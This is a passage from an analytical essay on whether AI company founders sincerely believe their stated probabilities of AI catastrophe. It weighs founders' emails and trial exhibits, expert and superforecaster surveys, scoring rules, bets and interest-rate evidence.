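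The conversation was only partly private, because MIRI (2014) recorded it, edited the transcript, and published it with a summary that all the participants had approved. But Amodei seems less worried than his hosts in the published version, and he had no obvious reason to understate his worry, since agreeing with Yudkowsky would have been a better way to impress the room. So the transcript is good evidence that in 2013 he thought the danger was worth discussing and that the people most worried about it were probably wrong about how it would arise.

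In July 2017 Dario Amodei, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave an interview to the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He said he could see no reason in principle why an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI roughly as capable as a human across the board) could not destroy humanity. But he disagreed with those who thought this likely, and called it a "tail risk" that people should take seriously. He thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as the technology approached. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is worth doing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

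Amodei's estimate seems to have risen considerably between 2017 and October 2023, when he said 10 to 25 per cent. Few people would call 25 per cent a tail risk, though some would call 10 per cent one. The wider definition he used in 2023 does not explain much of the change, because he already worried in 2017 that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might misuse AI. He founded Anthropic in between, so a cynic could say his estimate rose when a higher one became useful to him.

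A better explanation appears in jefftk (2017), *Conversation with Dario Amodei*, notes of a talk with him that the blogger Jeff Kaufman published in the same month as the interview. Amodei told Kaufman that the risk depended on how AGI arrived. If it took a long time, researchers would probably learn how to give machines complicated goals before the machines became powerful. If it came soon, because it needed only extensions of existing methods and "a lot of scaling", the risk would be much higher. Over the next few years, companies made language models far more capable, largely by training bigger ones on more data. Someone who meant what Amodei said in 2017 should therefore have become more worried. Amodei said it four years before he founded his company, so he could not have said it to help that company.

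Amodei's 2017 interview with Wiblin was partly a job advertisement, since OpenAI was looking for safety researchers. Amodei also said that many machine-learning researchers associated AI safety with stories of machines rising up against their creators, and worried that talking about it would feed those fears. He wanted to show them useful research that did not depend on frightening anyone. This gave him a reason to play the danger down, so the phrase "tail risk" may have implied a slightly lower probability than he believed.

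### Altman and Musk before OpenAI

In early 2015 Altman, then president of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, published two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. Altman (2015) wrote that its development was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but less likely to kill everybody. He said that it might not be possible to survive superhuman machine intelligence, and that although it could solve many of the world's problems, this was "not the default case". If by "default" he meant the most likely outcome, he thought the chance of a good outcome was less than half. In a later post, *Technology predictions*, he listed the view that such machines were ridiculous alongside Lord Kelvin's claim that X-rays were a hoax.

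Altman sounded much more pessimistic in his posts than Amodei did two years later, although Amodei is now the one known as a doomer. But their worries were not independent, since Altman thanked several people for reading drafts and singled out Amodei.

Altman asked governments to regulate the technology through a new agency. Companies would regularly show officials what their systems could do. Once the systems passed a certain level of capability, companies would have to develop them on computers with no connection to the outside world. Altman did not yet have an AI company that such rules could protect, but he was an investor. He wanted regulation to slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", with generous government funding for groups that complied. A suspicious reader might think he already had particular groups in mind.

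On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman sent Elon Musk an email that later became public in the litigation between them. He wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit, whose staff would receive start-up-like pay if it succeeded.

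Altman made this argument, that someone will build AI anyway, in private before he had a company to defend. That counts against the idea that OpenAI's leaders invented it later as an excuse. But he was also asking for help from Musk, who was very rich and known to be afraid of AI, so he had a strong reason to present his plan as an answer to that fear. In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman of having preyed on his concern about the existential dangers of AI. If so, the blog posts could have been the start of a long effort to win him over.

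A few weeks after that email, Altman told a conference that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime there would be great companies. He may have been joking. Still, the remark makes it a little harder to believe that he was pretending to be gravely worried to win Musk's trust, because someone doing that would have been foolish to joke about it in public. The remark fits better with someone who held the belief and did not find it an obstacle to business.

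Musk had been warning people since at least August 2014, when he wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that it was probably our biggest existential threat, and compared developing it to summoning a demon. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on AI safety. The gift is stronger evidence of his concern than a tweet, but it was only about a thousandth of his fortune. He owned no AI laboratory at the time, although he had invested in DeepMind, he said, to keep an eye on it. So the early record has better evidence that Musk and Altman were alarmed before they had laboratories of their own than that Amodei was.

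### The email about recruitment

Altman and Musk announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would share its work widely. Alexander attacked this plan in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He imagined a world that tries to prevent one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building them, and in which both hemispheres blow up within a week.

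On 2 January 2016, someone whose name OpenAI later blacked out sent Musk a link to this essay and asked for his response. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, replied to Musk and the other founders. He accepted that openness could be dangerous if AI improved itself very suddenly and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough computers could then copy OpenAI's work. He thought it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science, although sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup."

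OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to the company becoming less open. It is the clearest private evidence that recruitment shaped a public position the founders took. Researchers who joined because OpenAI shared its work were not told that its leaders expected to stop. If the founders were willing to withhold this from recruits, it is a little more likely that they would also withhold their real views on other subjects, including how dangerous they thought AI was.

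The same email is also evidence of fear, since Sutskever's reason for eventually becoming less open was that somebody might use OpenAI's research to build an unsafe AI. Amodei made the founders' reading of the name public in his 2017 interview, saying that people had misunderstood it and that it referred to distributing the benefits of AI rather than to open source. A careful recruit could have found this out, but most people probably relied on the name alone.

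The founders also chose a number for its effect. In November 2015 Musk advised Altman to announce much more than $100 million in funding, because otherwise they would sound hopeless next to Google and Facebook. He suggested $1 billion and promised to pay whatever other donors did not. OpenAI announced $1 billion, and in 2017 Wiblin introduced it as having that much "at their disposal". Musk had put in $38 million during its first years, according to *Live updates*, reports from the trial by the Californian television station KTVU, and OpenAI has said that other donors gave a little over $90 million. Given Musk's promise, the $1 billion was not exactly a lie, but OpenAI did not have that much money.

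The founders exaggerated their funding so that people would take them seriously as competitors to Google. They could also have exaggerated the probability of catastrophe, but it is less obvious that this would have served the same purpose in 2015, when many AI researchers thought the subject was embarrassing.

### Money and winning

Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder and now its president, had left the payments company Stripe before joining. In *My path to OpenAI*, his public account of the decision, he wrote that he could imagine working happily for the rest of his life on one problem, "moving humanity to safe human-level AI". He also kept a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the trial. In 2017, when the founders were arguing about whether to turn OpenAI into a business, he asked himself in the journal, "what will take me to $1B?" In another entry that autumn, he worried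 that saying they were committed to the non-profit would have been a lie if they became a company three months later.

Brockman did not write his journal to persuade anyone, so it is better evidence of what he wanted than his blog. He evidently wanted to be very rich. This does not show that the blog was false, since he could also have had the aims he stated there, but he left out the motive that readers would have found least admirable. That is a reason to be cautious about Amodei's remark to Wiblin, in the same year, that he had no interest in getting rich from AGI because money would mean something quite different afterwards. The remark may well have been true, but we have no diary of his to check it against.

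Alexander quotes a story from the New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Altman that makes Brockman look worse. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent a "catastrophic" arms race, which might eventually answer to an international body like NATO. He remembers that whatever he said, Brockman kept coming back to how they could raise more money and win. Hedley was recalling an argument he had lost nine years earlier, but his account agrees with the journal.

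If Brockman had been worried about an arms race, we might expect him to have shown some interest in a plan to prevent one. But people who want to win may still believe in the danger, and as Marta's case showed, fear may give them more reason to want it. Fear would not explain Brockman's question about $1 billion, though.

Musk's emails often combine fear with a wish to win. In February 2016, when OpenAI and DeepMind were competing to hire the same researchers, he told Brockman to pay whatever it took. He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its philosophy of one mind to rule the world. He could have meant all of this, but he was also urging a colleague to spend more on salaries, and the danger he described was a good reason to do so.

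Josh Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified about a similar mixture. In February 2018 Musk told the staff that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. As Achiam understood it, Musk wanted to build it very fast because he worried that somebody else would do the wrong thing with it. When Achiam objected that racing was unsafe, Musk called him a jackass. His colleagues later gave him a golden trophy in the shape of a jackass. KTVU reports that it came from Amodei, with a message to never stop being a jackass for safety.

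Achiam is not a neutral witness, since he testified on OpenAI's side and has a stake in the company worth more than $50 million. But he had no reason to invent the trophy, which flatters Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor. The trophy is a small piece of evidence that Amodei cared about the danger of racing when he had no outside audience to impress, though he may also have enjoyed annoying Musk.

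The founders also privately feared one another. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email rejecting Musk's terms for a new company. They said that OpenAI's purpose was to avoid a dictatorship based on AGI, and that Musk himself feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create one. They argued that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

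This email seems to me to be some of the best evidence that fear guided a decision. Brockman and Sutskever were not trying to please either recipient, and they risked losing their biggest donor. However, they feared that one man would control the technology. That counts as a catastrophe in Amodei's broad sense, but it is not extinction, and the email doesn't show how likely they thought extinction was. It was also in their interest to stop Musk from taking control.

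The New Yorker profile also described notes Amodei made while at OpenAI, and memos Sutskever wrote about Altman in 2023, before the board briefly dismissed him as CEO. At the trial, Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that Sutskever had accused him of a consistent pattern of lying, and Altman disagreed with this description. Witnesses also accused Altman of misleading colleagues about OpenAI's safety procedures. People who thought safety was only marketing would have had less reason to be angry about being misled on it. But Sutskever's memos are about whether Altman could be trusted, and a person can object to being lied to whatever he believes about AI catastrophe.

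### What the trial could not show

The documents from Musk v. OpenAI are not a fair sample of what the founders wrote. Musk's lawyers looked for evidence that Altman and Brockman had abandoned a charity to get rich, while OpenAI's lawyers looked for evidence that Musk had wanted a profitable company himself, as long as he controlled it. The exhibits are unsurprisingly full of discussion of money and control, and we can learn very little from that emphasis about whether the founders also worried about AI catastrophe.

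Nobody at the trial was trying to find out how likely the founders thought extinction was. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made clear early on that she did not want it to become a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The jury decided in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late, and she accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore never ruled on whether anyone had deceived him.

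An email in which Altman admitted faking his fear of AI to get Musk's money would have been extremely useful to Musk at the trial. In KTVU's account of the closing arguments, Musk's lawyer relied on Brockman's journal and did not mention such an admission. Suppose we began by thinking Altman's fear was equally likely to be fake or real. People who are pretending don't usually write it down, so if it was fake, there might be a 20 per cent chance that he had admitted it in writing and that Musk's lawyers had found and used the admission. The absence of an admission would then reduce the probability that he was faking only from 50 to about 44 per cent.

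Private messages can also mislead about what people believe, because people perform for their friends. In February 2023 Altman texted Musk about how much it hurt when Musk attacked OpenAI in public. Musk apologised for hurting him, but said that "the fate of civilization is at stake". He may have believed that, but it was also a good excuse for attacking a company he would be competing with a few months later.

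Early statements can also be out of date. Altman's 2015 post is often quoted to show that his warnings were sincere all along, but it doesn't settle what he believes in 2026. If it did, the 2013 conversation would likewise show that Amodei is not especially worried about AI today.

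## Surveys, bets and prices as measures of belief

Amodei might gain something from the probability of catastrophe he gives on stage. A researcher who answers a confidential survey has much less to gain, because an answer that nobody connects with her can't win her investors, recruits or an interview. If such researchers gave far lower probabilities than the heads of AI companies, we would have some reason to suspect the company heads of exaggerating.

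### What researchers answer in confidence

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It collected answers for its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). It wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 2,052 replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

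AI Impacts asked survey respondents what probability they put on future advances in AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. In October 2023 the median answer to the same question was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

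| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the results | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving 10% or more | 41% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings together |

The median doubled, but opinion probably moved much less. People answer this kind of question in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when the share of respondents who say 10 or more rises from 49 to 51 per cent. The mean rose by only about two points. Some of the press also confused the two averages. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 2023 median of 5 per cent the mean. The mean was three times as high because a minority gave very large numbers.

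In the latest survey, 26 per cent of the researchers who replied put the risk at 25 per cent or more. Amodei's estimate of 10 per cent is therefore an ordinary answer, and his estimate of 25 per cent falls at about the edge of the top quarter. He also counts a wider range of disasters than the survey did, which makes his estimate less extreme than it looks. Hubinger's estimate is more unusual, because it covers only ten years and counts only the death of everyone.

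These answers give fairly good support to Alexander's claim that experts outside the big companies are as worried as those inside them. But a founder who made up a number would probably pick one that other experts had already given.

Researchers disagree widely. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent (Kauk 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found a similar spread when it asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put it at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and some thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

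Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, but did not ask them for probabilities. Of these, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, since someone who thinks the risk is 2 per cent may find that worrying and still believe that people who say 25 per cent are exaggerating.

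Field also asked people in different professions whether the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. If everyone in the business benefited from talking up the danger, we might have expected industry staff to agree less than academics did, though Field surveyed fewer than twenty industry staff.

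The gap between safety researchers and everyone else may exist because worried people choose to work on safety, because working on safety makes people worry, or because people come to believe in a danger when their salary depends on it. Field favours differences in knowledge as the explanation. In his study, the people least familiar with terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek things like self-preservation, tended to be the least concerned. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and most of his ten or so safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.

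### Forecasters with a record

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk that compared experts with "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well on earlier forecasting questions. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. For an AI-caused disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 12 and 2 per cent.

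Superforecasters have a reputation for accuracy to protect and do not sell AI, so their low numbers are the best survey evidence for the view that the company heads exaggerate. But they answered before ChatGPT was released, and they underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI reached that standard in July 2025.

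By 2026 superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the public 2037. That spring the institute also asked about the chance of an AI disaster that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, concludes from this work that AI will probably not kill us all, but that the odds that it will are still worryingly high.

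The superforecasters' low estimate doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. Experts with nothing to gain gave an estimate eight times as high, so people can sincerely differ by that much.

### Who replies, and how the question is worded

The share of researchers who reply to the AI Impacts survey has fallen each time it has been run. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21 per cent in 2016, and by 2024 the rate was 10 per cent. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not bother to open such a survey, and that their answers would have differed from those of the researchers who replied.

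Nonresponse bias could matter a great deal. Suppose half of those who replied put the risk at 10 per cent or more, but only a fifth of those who didn't reply would have. With a response rate of 10 per cent, the true share among all researchers would be 23 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a check for such bias in the 2023 survey, which found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the groups that could be compared, but nobody knows what those who didn't reply think about extinction.

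The numbers could also be too low. AI Impacts thinks it probably reached too few researchers at the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which it took its list. If those researchers worry more than academics, the survey understates how worried researchers are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mentions that surveys may also attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner and fear it either more or less.

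Selection can strongly affect survey averages. People who chose to attend an event about AI risk at Harvard answered a version of the AI Impacts question beforehand, and their average was 50.5 per cent. Palisade's interviews with current and former AI company staff have the same limitation. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were most likely to agree. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, told Palisade that the chance of extinction was about that of a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10 per cent.

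The wording of a question can change the answer as much as the choice of respondents does. In 2023, some researchers were asked about a disaster caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for AI advances in general, even though losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster. Adding a hundred-year limit to the general question left the median at 5 per cent. Respondents may have thought any catastrophe would come within a century, or they may have used 5 per cent to mean "small, but not nothing" and paid little attention to the details.

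AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2042. For a nearly identical question, when every occupation would become fully automatable, the date was 2098, 56 years later. If researchers haven't worked out a consistent view of when powerful AI will arrive, we should not read much into whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 5 or 10 per cent.

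Researchers can also raise a percentage by defining catastrophe more broadly. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave anonymous estimates over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 per cent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, or losses of $100 billion, which a single very bad hurricane can cause.

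Results differ again when a survey does not ask for numbers. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30 per cent called it very plausible and another 33 per cent somewhat plausible. When a different study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what worried them most, only 3 per cent named existential risk. A researcher might think the risk is 10 per cent and still not name it first, because she thinks about deepfakes or job losses more often. But the result suggests that most researchers come up with this probability when asked for it, and that it probably guides little of what they do.

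Kauk has shown that a speaker can produce a typical number without any belief behind it. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 per cent. Their answers varied far less than researchers' answers do. Almost a fifth of their explanations referred to experts, surveys or forecasters, so Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what people had written. Researchers who have read that the median is 10 per cent may repeat it too, and a new survey would then count some of the same opinions twice.

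### Expressive answers

Survey answers can also express an attitude more than a belief. Political scientists have studied this in the United States, where Democrats and Republicans give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Partisans may believe different things, or they may be showing support for their party.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock and colleagues offered some survey respondents a small payment for each correct answer. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions shrank by more than half. When they also paid a little for answering "don't know", it shrank by about 80 per cent. Markus Prior and colleagues found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that payments reduced the gap, and so did an on-screen message asking people to answer accurately. Since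 payment gave respondents no new information, many of those who gave partisan answers without it must have known better, or known that they didn't know the answer.

An experiment by Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks shows the same thing more plainly. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, they showed people unlabelled photographs of his crowd and of Barack Obama's in 2009, and asked which had more people. Obama's crowd was obviously larger, but 15 per cent of Trump's voters chose the picture of Trump's, against 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's. Some of those 15 per cent presumably recognised the picture and chose it to support him.

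Later researchers have disputed how common such answers are. Adam Berinsky, in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), looked for them among people who endorsed political rumours, such as the claim that Obama was a Muslim, and found few. Matthew Graham and Omer Yair found that most Republicans who said fraud had decided the 2020 election seemed to believe it. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar paid people for correct answers and found that most of the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers remained.

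Payment is also an imperfect test, because someone who wants the money may give the answer she expects the researchers to mark as correct, even if she thinks they are wrong. A smaller gap then shows that she knows the official answer, but she may still not believe it.

An AI researcher could answer expressively in either direction. She might write 30 per cent to show that she takes the danger seriously, or 0 because she is tired of hearing about killer robots. Answers near 0 and near 70 may both be partly expressive, and it is hard to say which way this moves the average. Political scientists can test for expressive answers to a question about past unemployment by paying respondents for accuracy and seeing who changes their answer, but that test requires a known correct answer, which researchers don't have for the probability of extinction.

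### Paying for honest probabilities

Economists have worked out how to pay people for honest probabilities when somebody will be there to check. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p, and she reports q. Under the quadratic scoring rule she receives 1 − (1 − q)² pounds if it rains and 1 − q² pounds if it stays dry. Her expected payment is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (p − q)²

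Only the last term depends on what she reports, and it is zero only when q equals p. If she believes the chance is 10 per cent and says 25, she loses 2.25 pence more on average than if she had said 10. Economists call a rule "proper" if, like this one, it gives people the highest expected payoff for reporting what they believe.

Now suppose the forecast is about extinction. If it happens, she can't be paid or spend the money, so the first half of the formula disappears. Her expected payment is (1 − p) × (1 − q²), which is largest when she reports q = 0, whatever she believes. Someone who was 90 per cent sure that AI would kill everyone would earn the most by saying it was impossible. Paying her £1 in advance and collecting q² pounds if the world survives gives her the same incentive.

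In 2021, Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, one of several suggested ways around this problem. They put forecasters into two teams and pay each team for predicting the other's median answer. If each team expects the other to work hard and answer honestly, its best prediction is its own best estimate of the truth.

But people can also do well under reciprocal scoring by guessing the popular answer. Suppose Elif has studied AI for years and believes the risk is 40 per cent, but expects the other team to say 5. She would score best by writing 5. Both teams could settle on 10 per cent because it is the number everybody has heard. Reciprocal scoring therefore works best when no forecaster knows much that the others don't, whereas a company insider presumably knows things they don't.

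Reports can also confuse a forecast of what will happen with a forecast of what a panel will say. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts forecast what share of panellists would say, in 2030, that AI had progressed rapidly. The average forecast was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and corrected it after a critic objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. An expert could be certain that progress will be rapid and still predict that only 23 per cent of the panel will say so.

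Drazen Prelec, an economist at MIT, proposed a different scheme in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004). Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give it. She earns more if her answer is more common than people predicted. Suppose half of a group says the risk is at least 10 per cent, while the group on average predicted that 40 per cent would. Everyone in that half scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.22. The others score ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6), or about −0.18.

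This scheme rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who fears AI will expect fear to be more common than a calm person would. She should therefore think that the group underestimates how many people share her fear, and that the honest answer will earn her more. The scheme needs a large group whose members reason in this way and don't arrange their answers in advance. Because it pays only for sincerity, a group that honestly believed something false would be paid just as well.

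A simpler substitute is to ask people about near-term events and check whether those who predict them well are also the ones who fear extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who worried about AI and 11 who didn't. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent. The participants spent weeks looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point.

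Short-run questions can't yet settle who is right about extinction, but they can test whether a speaker has beliefs about AI that guide his actions. A founder who claims that superintelligence is two years away should make specific predictions about the next six months and bet money on them. He can collect if he wins those bets, which he couldn't do with a bet on extinction.

### A bet on the end of the world

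In January 2017 Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a bet with Yudkowsky on the end of the world. Caplan paid him $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky promised to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Because the money is paid upfront, the person who expects doom can use it even if he is right.

If Yudkowsky ignores the delay, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − p), where p is his probability of doom by 2030. This equals the $100 he received when p is 50 per cent, so the bet may seem to show that he thought doom by 2030 was more likely than not.

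But the bet is also a 13-year loan, and Yudkowsky could have wanted the loan. Suppose he would otherwise have had to borrow at 5 per cent a year above inflation. A debt of $100 would have grown to 100 × 1.05¹³, or about $189. If p is his probability of catastrophe, his expected repayment on the bet is $200 × (1 − p), which is less than $189 if p is more than about 6 per cent. At a real borrowing rate of 3 per cent, the break-even point is about 27 per cent. If his real borrowing rate is above about 5.5 per cent, which is much less than people pay on credit card debt, he should take the bet even if he thinks there is no danger.

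We can infer even less about Caplan's beliefs from his side of the bet. If the world survives, he earns about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If a safe investment would have earned him 1 per cent, he should take the bet as long as he thinks the chance of doom is below about 43 per cent and trusts Yudkowsky to pay.

Yudkowsky gave another reason for the bet, joking that he hoped to use Caplan's famous record of winning public bets to make the world survive. With $100 at stake, a joke or publicity for a cause could easily outweigh the expected profit.

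We should therefore be careful about inferring someone's p(doom) from a bet. Like the homeowner's flood insurance, a bet shows at best that a person's probability is above or below some threshold, and we can't calculate the threshold without knowing what else that person could have done with the money. A refusal is no easier to interpret. Someone who sincerely puts the risk of extinction by 2030 at 25 per cent, and who can borrow at 3 per cent, ought to turn down the terms that Yudkowsky accepted. A rich founder might also refuse, because he has little use for the money now and would have to repay it in most of the futures he expects.

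Larger stakes would rule out bets made as jokes, but few people would lend a million dollars for 13 years to somebody who thinks he will never have to repay it. Ordinary prediction markets fail for the same reason as scoring rules, because nobody could collect a payout after human extinction. The price of a contract that pays out on extinction should therefore be close to zero even if every trader thinks extinction is likely.

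### What interest rates can tell us

Everybody who saves or borrows is also making a bet about the future. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that we could learn from interest rates whether investors expect AI either to transform the world or to end it. If you think you may be dead in ten years, you have less reason to save for your old age. You also have less reason to save if you think AI will make everyone enormously rich, because an extra £1,000 will mean little to you by then. In both cases people save less and try to borrow more, which should raise real interest rates (rates after inflation).

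A standard formula in economics, which goes back to Ramsey, makes this precise:

r = ρ + δ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, g is 2 per cent, γ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, r is 3 per cent. If everyone believed in a 25 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, δ would be about 2.9 per cent and r would be 5.9 per cent. If they instead expected no risk of extinction but growth of 30 per cent a year, r would be 31 per cent.

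Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument in January 2023, when long-term real rates in rich countries were roughly 1 to 2 per cent. They concluded that markets did not expect either kind of transformation within thirty years. They also found that countries where people expected more growth tended to have higher long-term real rates, so the theory has some support outside AI.

The most obvious reply is that investors may not have thought about the risk of AI catastrophe. Most buyers of thirty-year government bonds manage pension funds or central bank reserves, and many have rules about what they must hold. Chow and his co-authors answer that anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. But that bet could take decades to pay off, and if the profit came just before extinction, the investor would have little time to spend it.

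Others reply that AI might also give people reasons to save more. A worker who thinks AI may take her job in five years ought to save while she has a salary. If the gains go mostly to people who own shares in AI companies, ordinary people may not expect to get richer. Some forms of AI could therefore push interest rates down, so rates could be low even if people are quite afraid of AI.

Fear of extinction at the level Hubinger describes would also be hard to detect in interest rates, because a 10 per cent chance within ten years adds only about one percentage point to the real rate. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected American bonds rose by about three points between 2021 and 2023, mostly because the central bank was fighting inflation. Expectations of explosive growth should be much easier to detect.

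Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of this noise in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at how American bond yields moved when companies released major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks. On the theory above, investors either expected slower growth than before or worried less about extreme outcomes, including extinction. We would expect the opposite if the new models had persuaded investors that Amodei was right.

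But bond yields reflect investors' beliefs, weighted by how much money each investor controls. Amodei, Musk and Hinton could all be sincere without moving government bond yields worldwide, since even Musk's fortune is small next to those markets and most of it is in his own companies. Low rates are evidence that investors disagree with the people who warn about AI, or have not listened to them, but not that the warnings are insincere.

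## What researchers give up when they act on their warnings

We might learn what a particular researcher believes from her own sacrifices, but we can't learn it from bond yields. By Spence's test, her sacrifices reveal her beliefs if someone in her position who thought AI was safe would not have made them.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but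 were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

He also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe everyone out before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the public estimates understate what these people believe. But this is hearsay, he named nobody, and he had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

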